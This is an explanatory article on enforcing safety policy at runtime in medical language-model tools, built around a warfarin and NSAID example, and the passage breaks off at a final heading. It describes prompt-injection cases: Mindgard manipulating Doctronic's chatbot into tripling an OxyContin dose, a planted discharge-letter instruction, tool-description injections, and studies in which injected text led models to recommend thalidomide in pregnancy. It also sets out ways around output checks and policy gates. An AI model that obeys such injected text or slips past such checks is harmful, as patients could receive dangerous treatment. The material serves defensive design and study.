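# Enforcing Safety Policy at Runtime in Medical Tools Built on Language Models

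## What is a medical LLM tool made of, and where does its safety policy act?

A medical LLM tool is software that uses a large language model (LLM) to answer questions, draft documents or carry out tasks in health care. The model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists note-taking for clinicians and triage in emergency departments among the uses. Newer tools also read the patient's record and place orders in it.

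A clinic that runs such a tool needs a safety policy, a stated set of rules for what the tool may say, read, order or leave to a clinician. The clinic can ask the model to follow those rules or have program code apply them while the tool is in use, which is called runtime enforcement. Either way, the policy can stop being applied at several points in the system while the tool keeps answering as usual.

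### One request, from the screen to the record

For example, a nurse might ask a clinic's medication assistant for pain relief for a patient whose knee hurts. The patient takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and her last blood test gave an eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate, a measure of kidney function) of 24. A value below 30 means severely reduced function. Ibuprofen would be an obvious choice for many people, but it is an NSAID (non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug), and NSAIDs raise the risk of bleeding in someone on warfarin and can further harm weak kidneys. So the clinic has a rule that the assistant may not order an NSAID for a patient on warfarin with an eGFR below 30 without a signed override, which is a named clinician's recorded decision to depart from the rule.

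The nurse's request goes from the user interface to the orchestration, the code and settings that determine which model, prompt, documents, tools and checks a request passes through, and in what order. Orchestration is ordinary software and gets little attention, but it is responsible for much of what people attribute to the model. Here it assembles the model's input from a standing text written by the developer (the system prompt), the nurse's request, and perhaps two pages from the clinic's pain guideline. Fetching documents and adding them to the input so that the answer can draw on them is called retrieval.

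The model responds with text, which may include a tool call (a structured request to other software). The orchestration runs the call and returns the result, so the model never accesses the record directly. Calls to an electronic health record (EHR) commonly go through FHIR, the standard interface for reading and writing such records. A GET request reads data, and a POST request creates a new entry.

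*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) is a test environment of this kind, with 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. Its GET tools fetch data such as laboratory results, medication orders and clinical notes. Its POST tools create medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. On each turn, the model receives the task instruction and everything that has happened so far, then makes one or more calls. The software runs them, appends the results and starts the next turn. A task takes 27 tool calls on average, so one question from the nurse may take a couple of dozen passes through the loop, each with a longer input than the last.

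Tool content is whatever a tool returns. It can be structured data, such as the number 24 with a laboratory code and a date, or free text from outside the clinic, such as a discharge letter from another hospital.

The system has two outputs, text on the nurse's screen and orders in the record, and a safety policy has to cover both. If the assistant tries to post an order for ibuprofen, code in front of the FHIR server can stop it. If the assistant only writes that ibuprofen would be reasonable and the nurse then orders it by hand, that code has no tool call to inspect. Catching the advice requires an output check, which is a program or second model that inspects generated text before the tool shows or stores it.

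These components can fail even without an attacker. GPT-5.5, the best of the twelve models that Liu and colleagues tested, completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt and 28% on three out of three attempts. The failures came from fetching data, reasoning about it and carrying out actions. Failing to finish a task is different from placing a harmful order, and newer models may do better. Still, a clinic can hardly rely on a component whose results vary this much between runs to enforce a drug rule.

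### What the policy contains

The warfarin rule is a contraindication, meaning it forbids a treatment because of something true of this patient. *From Guardrails to Compilers* (Zheng, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a proposal without a built system, gives two similar rules. A patient on warfarin must not receive a drug that has a major interaction with it, and a patient with an eGFR below 30 must not receive the standard dose of a drug that the kidneys clear. The paper notes that such rules come from combining the proposed treatment with the patient's record over time. A check therefore needs the drug, the medication list and a recent eGFR, and it cannot produce a decision if any of them is missing.

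A limit of scope is simpler. The clinic's assistant may not order controlled drugs for anyone, so the drug's name is enough to tell whether an order breaks the limit. This limit matters for the same patient, since a model that has ruled out ibuprofen may well propose an opioid next.

A duty to escalate an emergency is different because the assistant can violate it without taking a forbidden action. Suppose the nurse mentions that the patient has had black stools, which can mean bleeding in the gut. The assistant must then flag an emergency and alert a doctor. If it keeps discussing the knee instead, code that inspects each proposed order will not catch the failure, because there is no order to inspect.

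Rules also differ in whether anyone may override them. Zheng and colleagues separate hard constraints, which the system should block, from softer norms, which a clinician may override with a recorded reason and a signature. They would treat a major drug interaction as a hard constraint. The clinic in the example is more lenient, so its rule requires an extra check to distinguish a genuine signature from a mere statement that one exists.

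### Trained in, written in the prompt, or enforced by code

A developer can train a policy into the model, adjusting it until it tends to refuse dangerous requests or warn about drug interactions. This protection is useful for broad matters because it is present in every product that uses the model. Training is a poor way to enforce the warfarin rule, however, because the clinic that buys the model usually has no say in its training, nobody can find a threshold of 30 by inspecting the model's parameters, and the resulting tendency may change with the next version.

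Staff can write a safety rule into the prompt in one sentence and change it the same afternoon, but compliance then depends on the model applying the rule before every order. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied this arrangement in a benchmark of airline customer service, where the model is told to follow a policy document and the booking tools carry out any well-formed request. With GPT-4o mini, a small model, 78% of the failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool error. Ordinary mistakes can also leave the database wrong, so this figure is not a count of rule violations, and airline booking is very different from prescribing.

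A stronger model, GPT-5.2, did not remove the problem. Code that checked the airline's rules rejected at least one proposed change in 43 of 250 runs. The true number of violations may be lower, because one of the four checks had been right only 5% of the time with the smaller model. Reddy and colleagues nevertheless take the result as a sign that the stronger model still attempts forbidden changes.

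The rule itself can also be written in code. A program between the model and the FHIR server looks up the medication list and the latest eGFR, compares the proposed drug with a list of NSAIDs, and blocks the order unless it finds a valid override. For the same order, record and rule, it gives the same result whatever the prompt contains. This program is a policy gate, meaning code outside the model that permits, blocks or escalates each proposed action according to explicit rules. If the coded rule is wrong or incomplete, the gate can make wrong decisions.

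*A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to medical devices. The model stays outside the trusted boundary, and deterministic code sets which resources it can reach, what it can propose and what effects a proposal can have. The paper rightly does not claim that the design is clinically safe, because limiting what the model can do does not ensure that the remaining options suit the patient.

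A clinic can use all three. Goh and colleagues propose a layered workflow. The system first verifies the user and limits the rate of requests, then screens the input, then checks that any tool call is within the model's permitted scope, and finally sends high-impact actions, such as changes to the record, to a person for approval. This framework is conceptual and includes no measurements of its own. A stronger reason not to rely on the prompt alone is how a model takes in text.

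### One input for instructions and data

The model receives the system prompt, the nurse's request, the guideline pages and the discharge letter as one sequence of tokens, which are short chunks of text. Any labels marking where the letter begins and ends are also tokens in that sequence.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares LLMs with databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Engineers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database engine can never interpret the data as an instruction. An LLM has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, so a sentence in the discharge letter can influence the prediction just as a sentence from the developer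 can.

Prompt injection is text that the model treats as an instruction even though it came from someone with no authority to give one. It is direct when the user types it and indirect when it arrives through tool content or retrieved documents. David C gives the example of an indirect injection in which a job applicant hides a line of text in a CV and the recruiter's screening tool follows it. In medicine, Goh and colleagues note that such text could be in imported clinical notes and external documents. Similar harm can occur without bad intent. For example, a model could follow a note from a colleague elsewhere that told the patient to continue ibuprofen, which was correct when it was written a month before she started warfarin.

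Developers can train models to prioritize instructions over text in the data that resembles an instruction, and they can mark which parts of the input are data. David C accepts that marking makes attacks harder, but he thinks it very possible that nothing will ever stop them completely. He advises designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that an LLM may be the wrong tool. His argument is based on how the models work, so a low success rate for attacks in one test does not refute it.

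### Silent bypass and complete mediation

Suppose the model proposes ibuprofen and nothing stops the order. The FHIR server stores it and returns a confirmation, the assistant reports that pain relief is on its way, and the log shows a successful request. This is a silent bypass, meaning an action or answer that escapes the safety policy without an error, alert or log entry that shows it. Reddy and colleagues contrast their airline tools with retail tools that check their own preconditions, so that a forbidden cancellation raises an error and changes nothing. The same model mistake can therefore go unnoticed or raise an error, depending on whether the tool checks for it.

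Complete mediation means that every action goes through the policy gate, with no other path to the same effect. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, described a "reference monitor" that validates every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism has to be tamper-proof, always run, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Because it must always run, Anderson concluded that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards. In the clinic, a nightly job that renews repeat prescriptions without going through the gate would need as much scrutiny as the gate.

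*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) stated the principle of complete mediation, which requires a check for authority on every access to every object. The principle covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. Saltzer and Schroeder were also suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The same suspicion is warranted in a clinic. If a patient's eGFR was 41 in March and is 24 in June, a stored "allowed" from March is wrong.

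Their paper also explains why a rule like the clinic's, which allows every drug except those on the NSAID list, is fragile. If someone leaves a brand name off the list, an order for that drug goes through, and in normal use nobody notices. If the clinic instead listed the painkillers that the assistant may order for such patients, the same mistake would block a harmless drug, and a nurse would complain within the day.

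LLM tools offer many paths around a safety control. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) note in *guardscope* that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through it, so they classify each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. "Prevented" means that something other than the policy, such as a network filter, blocked the action. Even with complete mediation, where every action is checked, the rule or the data it reads may be wrong.

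### Four routes past the warfarin rule

Zheng and colleagues list four weak points of clinical LLM tools: poisoned evidence, corrupted tool output, a series of permitted calls that together break an access policy, and later tampering with the audit log. Sorting failures by where they enter the system gives a slightly different list of four entry points, and an honest mistake can cause a failure at any of them.

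- Through the model's own output, the assistant recommends an NSAID in wording that the output check fails to match to the rule, and the nurse orders the drug by hand.
- Through text returned by a tool, an imported letter leads the model to report that a doctor has already signed an override, and the system accepts the report without looking for the signature.
- Through retrieved documents, an outdated or planted guideline page presents a short course of an NSAID as safe at this level of kidney function, and the answer cites it.
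- Through a change to the connecting code or the model, the eGFR starts to arrive under a new field name, and the check finds no value and fails open, which means that it lets the order through.

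## How can a model's own output get past a safety check?

When the clinic's assistant only writes that ibuprofen would be reasonable for the patient on warfarin, the output check is the last program to process that sentence before the nurse reads it. The check has to interpret the meaning of text, which is much harder than comparing an eGFR with 30.

### How an output check reaches a verdict

The simplest check is a keyword rule. A program compares the text with a list of words or patterns, such as the generic and brand names of every NSAID, and holds back whatever matches. It runs almost instantly and always gives the same result for the same text. But it holds back the correct advice "do not give her ibuprofen" and lets through "an ordinary anti-inflammatory from the pharmacy", which is dangerous for her.

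A classifier handles varied phrasing better. Developers train it on texts that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It then gives each new text a score, which developers usually treat as the probability that the text is unsafe, and they block texts that score above a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more dangerous answers but also blocks more harmless ones, and no cut-off avoids both errors unless the classifier separates the two groups perfectly. Even a good classifier has trouble with the ibuprofen sentence, because the advice is fine for most people with a sore knee. To detect the danger, the check also needs the patient's medication list and eGFR.

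In scored release, an LLM judge (a language model that decides whether another model's output or actions are safe) grades each draft on a scale instead of giving a yes or no. The system shows the draft only if the grade is good enough, and it can send a failed draft back for rewriting.

### CareGuardAI

*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers patients' medical questions and uses scores to decide whether to release each answer. First, a small model, Phi-3.5, sorts the question into one of six risk categories and looks for vulnerabilities such as pregnancy. If information is missing, it asks the patient multiple-choice questions. Fixed rules turn the result into instructions, such as not to prescribe, and GPT-4o mini drafts an answer under those instructions.

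Two judges then score the draft from 1 to 5. One scores safety risk, from harmless information at 1 to a threat to life at 5. The other scores the risk of hallucination, meaning a claim the model has made up, and uses the worse of two sub-scores, one for factual errors and one for faulty reasoning. The system releases the draft only if both scores are 2 or less. Otherwise it sends the judges' objections back to GPT-4o mini, for up to three rounds.

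The paper is inconsistent about what happens when a draft still fails after the last round. In the main text, the system blocks the draft and tells the patient to consult a professional, but in the pseudo-code it returns the draft and routes the case to a fallback or escalation. A developer who implemented the pseudo-code literally could show the patient an answer that never passed the safety check.

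If the program cannot read a score from a judge's garbled reply, it falls back on keyword scoring. The answer still gets a score, but from a cruder check, and staff cannot tell unless the log records the switch.

Nasarian and colleagues tested the system on three fixed sets of test questions. PatientSafeBench has 466 patient questions that tend to provoke unsafe answers, MedSafetyBench has 450 adversarial prompts about medical safety, and MedHallu has 200 questions, each with a true answer and a hallucinated one. The table gives the share of answers that scored 2 or less on both scales.

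| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-4o mini alone | CareGuardAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatientSafeBench | 466 | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| MedSafetyBench | 450 | 86.7% | 99.8% |
| MedHallu | 200 | 60% | 99.5% |

These are large gains, but the judges that control release also produce the scores. If a judge misclassifies an unsafe answer as safe, that answer counts as a success.

The hallucination judge makes such mistakes fairly often. In a separate test on MedHallu, it reached an AUROC of 77%, which means it would rate a randomly picked hallucinated answer as riskier than a randomly picked true one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nasarian and colleagues say it is weakest on plausible errors, which are also the ones a patient is least likely to notice. The judge is therefore too unreliable to establish that 199 of 200 answers were free of hallucination.

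Another comparison gives a rough estimate of how many violations the judges miss. The instructions alone cut the share of PatientSafeBench answers with a safety violation from 19.7% to 2.8% (about 13 answers), though the rate was still 11.3% for prescription requests. In the full system, the judges blocked 1.3% of answers and sent 0.2% back for rewriting, about seven in all. If the drafts and criteria were similar in both tests, the judges missed nearly half of the violations.

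The test of what each part contributes is harder to interpret. Without the hallucination judge, 42% of the MedHallu answers scored 3 or more for hallucination, compared with 0.5% with it. But the full system sent back only 0.5% of its drafts. The judge can only remove errors by sending drafts back, so it can't explain a drop this large, and something else must have differed between the runs.

Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one model to write the answers, that the benchmarks leave out much of real clinical practice, that no clinician takes part, and that the system refers many low-risk questions to a doctor. The system also has no access to the health record, so it could not apply the warfarin rule unless the patient knew her own eGFR. The average delay is 13.8 seconds per question.

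### Ways around the check

The most obvious way for a model's output to get past a check is through its wording, and this can happen without an attacker. A check that uses a list of drug names can miss a brand name from another country, a misspelling or an answer in a language that the developers never tested. Adding more names to the list helps it catch drugs but does little for a sentence like "take whatever worked for your back last spring", which doesn't name one.

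Harm by omission is harder to catch because the check only examines what the assistant wrote. If the patient mentions black stools and the assistant replies with two sensible paragraphs about resting the knee, every sentence passes. The same problem affects AI scribes, which turn consultations into written notes. Pursuit's *We need to regulate the ‘Wild West’ of medical AI scribes* cites studies in which scribes routinely left out important information. A check can catch an omission only if it specifies what the output should include, for instance through a rule that black stools in anyone on warfarin require an emergency warning.

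A safety measure can encourage omissions. Nasarian and colleagues measured professional tone, among other qualities, and their example of a bad tone is "This is very dangerous and you must act immediately." For a patient on warfarin with black stools, that is close to the right answer. Tone was not a condition for release in their system, but a developer who tuned the assistant to score well on it would teach it to leave out such warnings. In another of their examples, the system replaced a draft's specific doses for a child's fever with general advice and a suggestion to consult a professional. The risk score fell from 4 to 2, but the parent is better off only if the doses were wrong or a professional is easy to reach.

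Danger can also build up over several turns. A patient might mention warfarin in her first message and ask in her sixth how much ibuprofen people usually take for a sore knee. The dose on the packet correctly answers the sixth message but could be dangerous with warfarin. In CareGuardAI's pseudo-code, each judge receives only one question and one draft, so nothing in its input would show the problem. Nasarian and colleagues note that existing evaluations also mostly consist of single turns, so published miss rates provide little information about this failure. A developer can give the judge the whole conversation, but this adds delay and irrelevant text, which can make the judge miss the mention of warfarin.

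Output can also reach the reader before the check finishes. Chat products commonly stream an answer, showing each word as the model produces it, because people dislike waiting at an empty screen. But a judge like CareGuardAI's needs the complete draft. If the tool streams the text and deletes it when the judge rejects it, the nurse may already have read an answer that is logged as blocked. Checking sentence by sentence shortens the wait but can separate "ibuprofen is the usual choice" from the warning in the next sentence. To apply the policy before anyone reads any of the answer, the tool has to hold all of it back until the check ends.

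Finally, the output may be of a type that the check does not inspect. *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence*, a product documentation page from the data-platform company Cloudera, lists ten steps in a fixed order. The steps after the model runs are a check for personal data, the customer's own code, a judge for tool calls and, last, an output judge. The output judge runs only on natural-language responses, so the platform skips it for raw tool-call outputs.

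This division is reasonable because a different judge covers tool calls, but some tool calls contain prose. In PhysicianBench, the test environment of Liu and colleagues, one tool sends messages to patients. If the assistant used such a tool to recommend ibuprofen, the output judge would never read the advice. The tool-call judge could catch it, but only if the clinic had switched that judge on and told it to assess medical advice as well as whether the assistant may send messages. Putting a list of NSAID names in the keyword filter would not catch the assistant's recommendations either, because that filter checks only input.

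### What happens when checks are repeated or stacked

Suppose a check misses 5% of dangerous answers. If a model gives 20 dangerous answers and each has an independent chance of being missed, the chance that the check catches all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore about 64%.

Adding checks should, in theory, catch more unsafe answers, but it also blocks more legitimate requests. If two independent checks each miss 5% of unsafe answers, both will miss the same one only 0.25% of the time. But if five independent checks each pass 90% of legitimate requests, only 59% (0.9^5) will pass all five. Clinic staff who have the other 41% blocked will soon want to turn the checks off.

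Both calculations assume that the checks are independent, which is doubtful. CareGuardAI's two judges measure different things but run on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, so a gap in its medical knowledge affects both. Models from different companies have probably learned from much of the same public text. If two checks miss exactly the same answers, the combined miss rate stays at 5%. Similarly, five checks that each block 10% of requests would together block only 10% if they all blocked the same requests, but 50% if no two blocked the same one.

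Repeated attempts are rarely independent either. A keyword rule that lets a sentence through once will let it through every time. A user who rephrases after each refusal learns from it, so 64% may be too low for a determined person, though it may be too high for someone who repeats the same question. To find the real miss rate, the developers have to test the assembled system with the kind of persistence they expect from users.

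### Doctronic and the Utah pilot

The harm a bad sentence from a model can do depends on what the rest of the system does with it. This was the central issue in a dispute over Doctronic, a New York startup whose AI system handles prescription renewals in Utah.

A 2024 state law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily waive specific rules so that companies can test AI products, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). Doctronic received such a waiver and began its pilot around the start of 2026. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, patients confirm that they are in Utah, and the system reads their prescription history and asks clinical questions. It then either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. Doctronic told the state that its AI had matched physicians'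 treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but that figure comes from the company's own review and covers urgent care, not prescription renewals.

The pilot is limited to about 190 common drugs, none of them controlled substances or injectables. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot start a new one or change a treatment plan. In the first of three phases, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. In the last, doctors would review only 5–10% of renewals, according to The Next Web's opinion piece *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026).

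In March 2026, Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reported that the security firm Mindgard had manipulated Doctronic's chatbot. The testers used direct prompt injection to present false information as official guidance. The chatbot then tripled the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin, reclassified methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment and claimed that Covid-19 vaccines had been suspended. Axios gives examples but no success rate, though one tester said the system was among the easiest he had ever broken. Mindgard, which sells security testing, had contacted Doctronic's support team on 23 January and received an automated message two days later that the issue was resolved. It wrote again on 27 January to say the flaws remained, and Doctronic closed the ticket a second time.

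Most of the effects disappeared when the session ended. More worryingly, SC Media reported that an altered dose could enter a SOAP note, a standard format for recording what the patient reports and the clinician's findings, assessment and plan. The note could then go to a clinician for approval.

Doctronic argued that Mindgard's test of its public chatbot revealed little about the Utah pilot. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*, co-CEO Matt Pavelle called the Utah system "structurally different". He said it takes medications from the patient's records, can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, checks doses against external databases and refers anomalies to a doctor. The company also runs what it calls a guardian, another AI layer that monitors conversations for risky behaviour and emergencies. Pavelle said of the chatbot's statements about OxyContin that "that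 text doesn't authorize a prescription".

Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, answered that his firm could neither prove nor disprove that another version of the chatbot existed. The testers also argued that weaknesses in the underlying system could still cause harm if the guardrails around it failed. The state largely sided with the company. Its AI policy office concluded that the guardrails "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users" and that hard stops prevent the unauthorised dispensing of controlled drugs. The office also said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But a finding about typical users is weak evidence of how the system responds to someone trying to break it, and incident reports will not include harms that nobody recognises.

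The public chatbot's failure is good evidence that prompt instructions did not make that model follow its rules, but weak evidence about a drug list that separate code enforces. Whether it is evidence about the notes depends on how similar the two models are, which Mindgard's test could not show.

### Text that cannot prescribe can still persuade

Pavelle is right about authorisation. If a program accepts only renewals of listed drugs at the existing dose, no pharmacy will receive an order for a triple dose of OxyContin, even if the chatbot promises one and a keyword filter or a judge misses it. Gates of this kind are much stronger than output checks for the things they cover.

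The coded limits do not cover the reason for a renewal. The pilot's list includes apixaban, which reduces clotting as warfarin does. Suppose a patient mentions black stools, but the system's summary for the doctor says that she reports no bleeding. The drug is on the list, the dose is unchanged and a clinician prescribed it before, so the renewal satisfies every coded limit. The doctor is then the only remaining safeguard, and the summary is misleading. None of Mindgard's findings shows this happening in the pilot, but it would not require an attacker, because an ordinary omission from the summary has the same effect.

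A reviewing doctor can guard against such an error by reading the conversation or contacting the patient. A doctor who reads only the summary before signing is mostly relying on the model's judgement.

### The state's memorandum and the doctors' objections

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after it had taken effect. In April 2026 the board asked the state to suspend the pilot, and the state refused (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). The state said physicians were still reviewing every recommendation.

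The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026 then addresses the criticism that the system does not require the patient's full health record. It compares that record with data from Surescripts, a network that shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. The full record may contain kidney function, blood pressure, allergies and a discharge letter that stopped a drug. The Surescripts data are only what the memorandum calls a "fill record". For the patient in the clinic example, they would show the warfarin but not her eGFR of 24 or any ibuprofen she had bought off the shelf.

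The office considered requiring the full record or a telehealth appointment before any renewal. It decided against this, partly because an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose access. It also noted that pharmacists and telehealth services already renew drugs on limited information. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free appointment, and that it record the reason if they decline.

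One argument in the memorandum was that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which recent clinical data matter most. Yet the memorandum also proposes tighter rules for several drugs on that list, and some of these rules depend on such data. It would require current laboratory values on file and regular physician visits for apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which all raise the risk of bleeding, and a recent blood panel for the diuretic chlorthalidone. It would remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. If these precautions are necessary, the list still included some drugs that need a good clinical record.

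The proposed rule for the three bleeding-risk drugs also addresses the problem of the misleading summary. Before each refill, the system would ask fixed questions about signs of bleeding, recent use of NSAIDs or aspirin, and planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The outcome would no longer depend on how a model phrases a note, provided that the patient answers honestly and ordinary code stores those answers instead of a model's paraphrase. The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

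In May the state also published data from the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, which made up between 6% and 7% of all cases, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

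The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with one another. But the physicians based their decisions on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about bleeding or left out the answer, two reviewers could agree with it and with each other, and all three could be wrong.

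The American College of Physicians (2026) raised a related objection in a letter to the licensing board on 25 June. It argued that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently. It also warned of automation bias, clinicians' tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much. This bias would both inflate the agreement rate and weaken physician review. The college urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence supports them, including evidence on whether the system misses clinically significant problems. Physicians' groups have an interest in keeping physicians in the process, but checking for missed problems is still the right test. An evaluator could do this by having clinicians conduct new interviews with a sample of patients and comparing what they learn with the AI's summaries.

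### Where the pilot stands

In October 2026 a physician still had to approve every renewal the AI recommended, according to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), published on 4 November, reports that the state kept the programme but dropped two drugs from its list, although the state's own slides mention only one dropped drug. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026) sets a term of 12 months from signing, so the pilot's first term ends by early 2027 unless the parties extend it.

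Utah is expanding the approach. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) describes agreements with two large hospital systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, and a plan to involve third-party evaluators. The company August AI has approval for another refill pilot and needs the regulators' written consent before it reduces human oversight.

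Nolla Health's pilot goes further than Doctronic's because its AI can write first prescriptions for acne, but only for eight creams and other topical medicines. HealthDay reports that a physician reviews every prescription for the first 100 patients before it is sent. For the next 400, the AI sends prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them weekly afterwards. Later, the review drops to a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions. From the 101st patient on, a wrong prescription can therefore reach the pharmacy before any clinician has read it, and the main limit on the harm it can do is the short list of low-risk drugs.

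## How can text returned by a tool override the policy?

A model that would otherwise never suggest ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin may do so because of something it reads while working on the answer. Tools return much of what it reads, and people outside the clinic write a good part of that text.

### How outside text reaches the model

The patient's record is the most obvious channel. Discharge letters and notes arrive from other hospitals, and patients send messages through the clinic's website. Software converts scanned paper letters to text, sometimes wrongly. Clinicians also copy passages from old notes and other systems into new notes, as Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner point out in *The Model Knows Better* (2026), so a wrong sentence can keep appearing in the record long after the letter it came from. Models that accept images can also read words inside a photograph or scan.

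An attacker doesn't need access to the assistant to plant such text. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), an indirect attacker only has to place content where the system will find it, such as in a document or database record. Another such place is a guideline library, and the medical benchmark *MPIB* (2026) has a separate set of tests for it.

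Tool descriptions are easier to overlook. Before a model can call a tool, the orchestration gives it a short description, possibly written by an outside vendor, of what the tool does and which values it takes. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built simulated workplaces in 14 domains, including medicine, and attacked agents (models that carry out tasks through tools) in them. Instructions planted in tool descriptions and in the agents' reusable skill files worked more often than those planted in ordinary data such as emails, perhaps because models treat such data as more external. *SecPO* (2026) describes a medical case from the same platform in which an instruction in a tool description led one model to return the wrong diagnosis, although its developers had trained it to resist injections.

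Finally, middleware, which is software between the user and the model, can alter a message before the model receives it. Examples include a browser extension and a company's service that adds its own prompt and forwards the result. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* considers a service that changes the prompt without the user seeing it. One of the attacker's aims in that study is to make the model prescribe ibuprofen more often. The altered text is not strictly tool content, because the model receives it as part of the user's request.

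### A letter with an instruction

Suppose another hospital's discharge letter for the patient with the sore knee contains an instruction for AI software to treat an NSAID override as signed.

1. The receptionist files the letter in the EHR.
2. The nurse asks for pain relief, and the model requests the medication list, the latest eGFR and any recent documents.
3. The orchestration adds the results, including the letter, to the model's input.
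4. The model treats the sentence as an instruction and proposes an order for ibuprofen, with the override field marked as signed.
5. The orchestration sends the order towards the FHIR server.

If the clinic's rule exists only in the prompt, the order bypasses it without any warning. A policy gate that relies on the override field also lets the order through, because the model filled in that field. But a gate that looks up the signature itself finds none and blocks the order, even though the letter misled the model.

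### A letter that is merely wrong

Suppose the letter contains no instruction, only the statement "anticoagulant stopped". This may have been true when the hospital wrote it. The surgeons paused warfarin before a procedure, and the patient's own doctor restarted it a week later. The model infers from the letter that the warfarin rule no longer applies, and its reply to the nurse approves ibuprofen.

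Sakib and colleagues use the term prompt injection for persuasive text as well as instructions, but an honest error like this has no attacker behind it. It also contains no instruction, so a model that ignored every instruction in the letter could still treat the sentence as true.

A gate that reads the medication list directly would find warfarin and block the order, but not the advice. That protection fails if the assistant also maintains the list. The assistant can mark warfarin as stopped, because the letter says so, and then order ibuprofen. The gate checks the updated list, finds no warfarin and allows the order, because a low eGFR alone does not trigger the clinic's rule. The log shows a routine update and an order that passed its check.

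### Lee and colleagues' altered messages

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) measured how often added text leads a model to recommend dangerous treatment. They wrote 12 scenarios, such as a pregnant woman with nausea and a patient with toothache, and ran each as a six-turn conversation with three small commercial models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. In the attacked version, a program added text to the patient's third message. Some additions fitted the patient's details, while others cited invented studies or guidelines. The researchers checked whether the fourth turn contained an unsafe recommendation, such as an opioid for the toothache.

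Three runs per scenario and model gave 108 attacked conversations and 108 controls. The models gave unsafe advice in 94.4% of the attacked conversations and 3.7% of the controls. GPT-4o mini and Gemini gave unsafe advice in every attacked conversation, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36. At the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, the unsafe recommendation persisted in 69.4% of the attacked conversations. Claude 3 Haiku recovered more often than the others, with 14 of its 36 conversations still unsafe.

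The paper also breaks the results down by severity of harm, but those figures do not match its list of scenarios. For example, the five scenarios at the highest severity level should give 45 attacked conversations, but the paper reports 36. The overall and per-model rates are more reliable.

In October 2025 the team tested a refined attack on three flagship models of the time, using only the scenario in which the model recommends thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The attack succeeded in five of five runs on GPT-5, five of five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the control runs produced the recommendation. These results show that large models were vulnerable, but five runs per model are too few to estimate a precise success rate. An attack that works half the time would still succeed in all five runs in about 3% of such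 tests.

In both experiments, the added text reached the model as part of the user's own message. The study therefore measures the effect of malicious code in a browser or middleware changing a message in transit, not the effect of a sentence in an EHR document. Lee and colleagues argue that attacks could also come through health records, which is plausible, but the success rate could be quite different. Developers train models to follow the user and to be wary of instructions in tool content, so text in a discharge letter may well have less influence. This training gives little protection when the user's message itself is altered, because the model cannot distinguish the added words from the patient's. A clinic has to protect those messages by securing the browser and the connection.

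### Hidden text in cancer images

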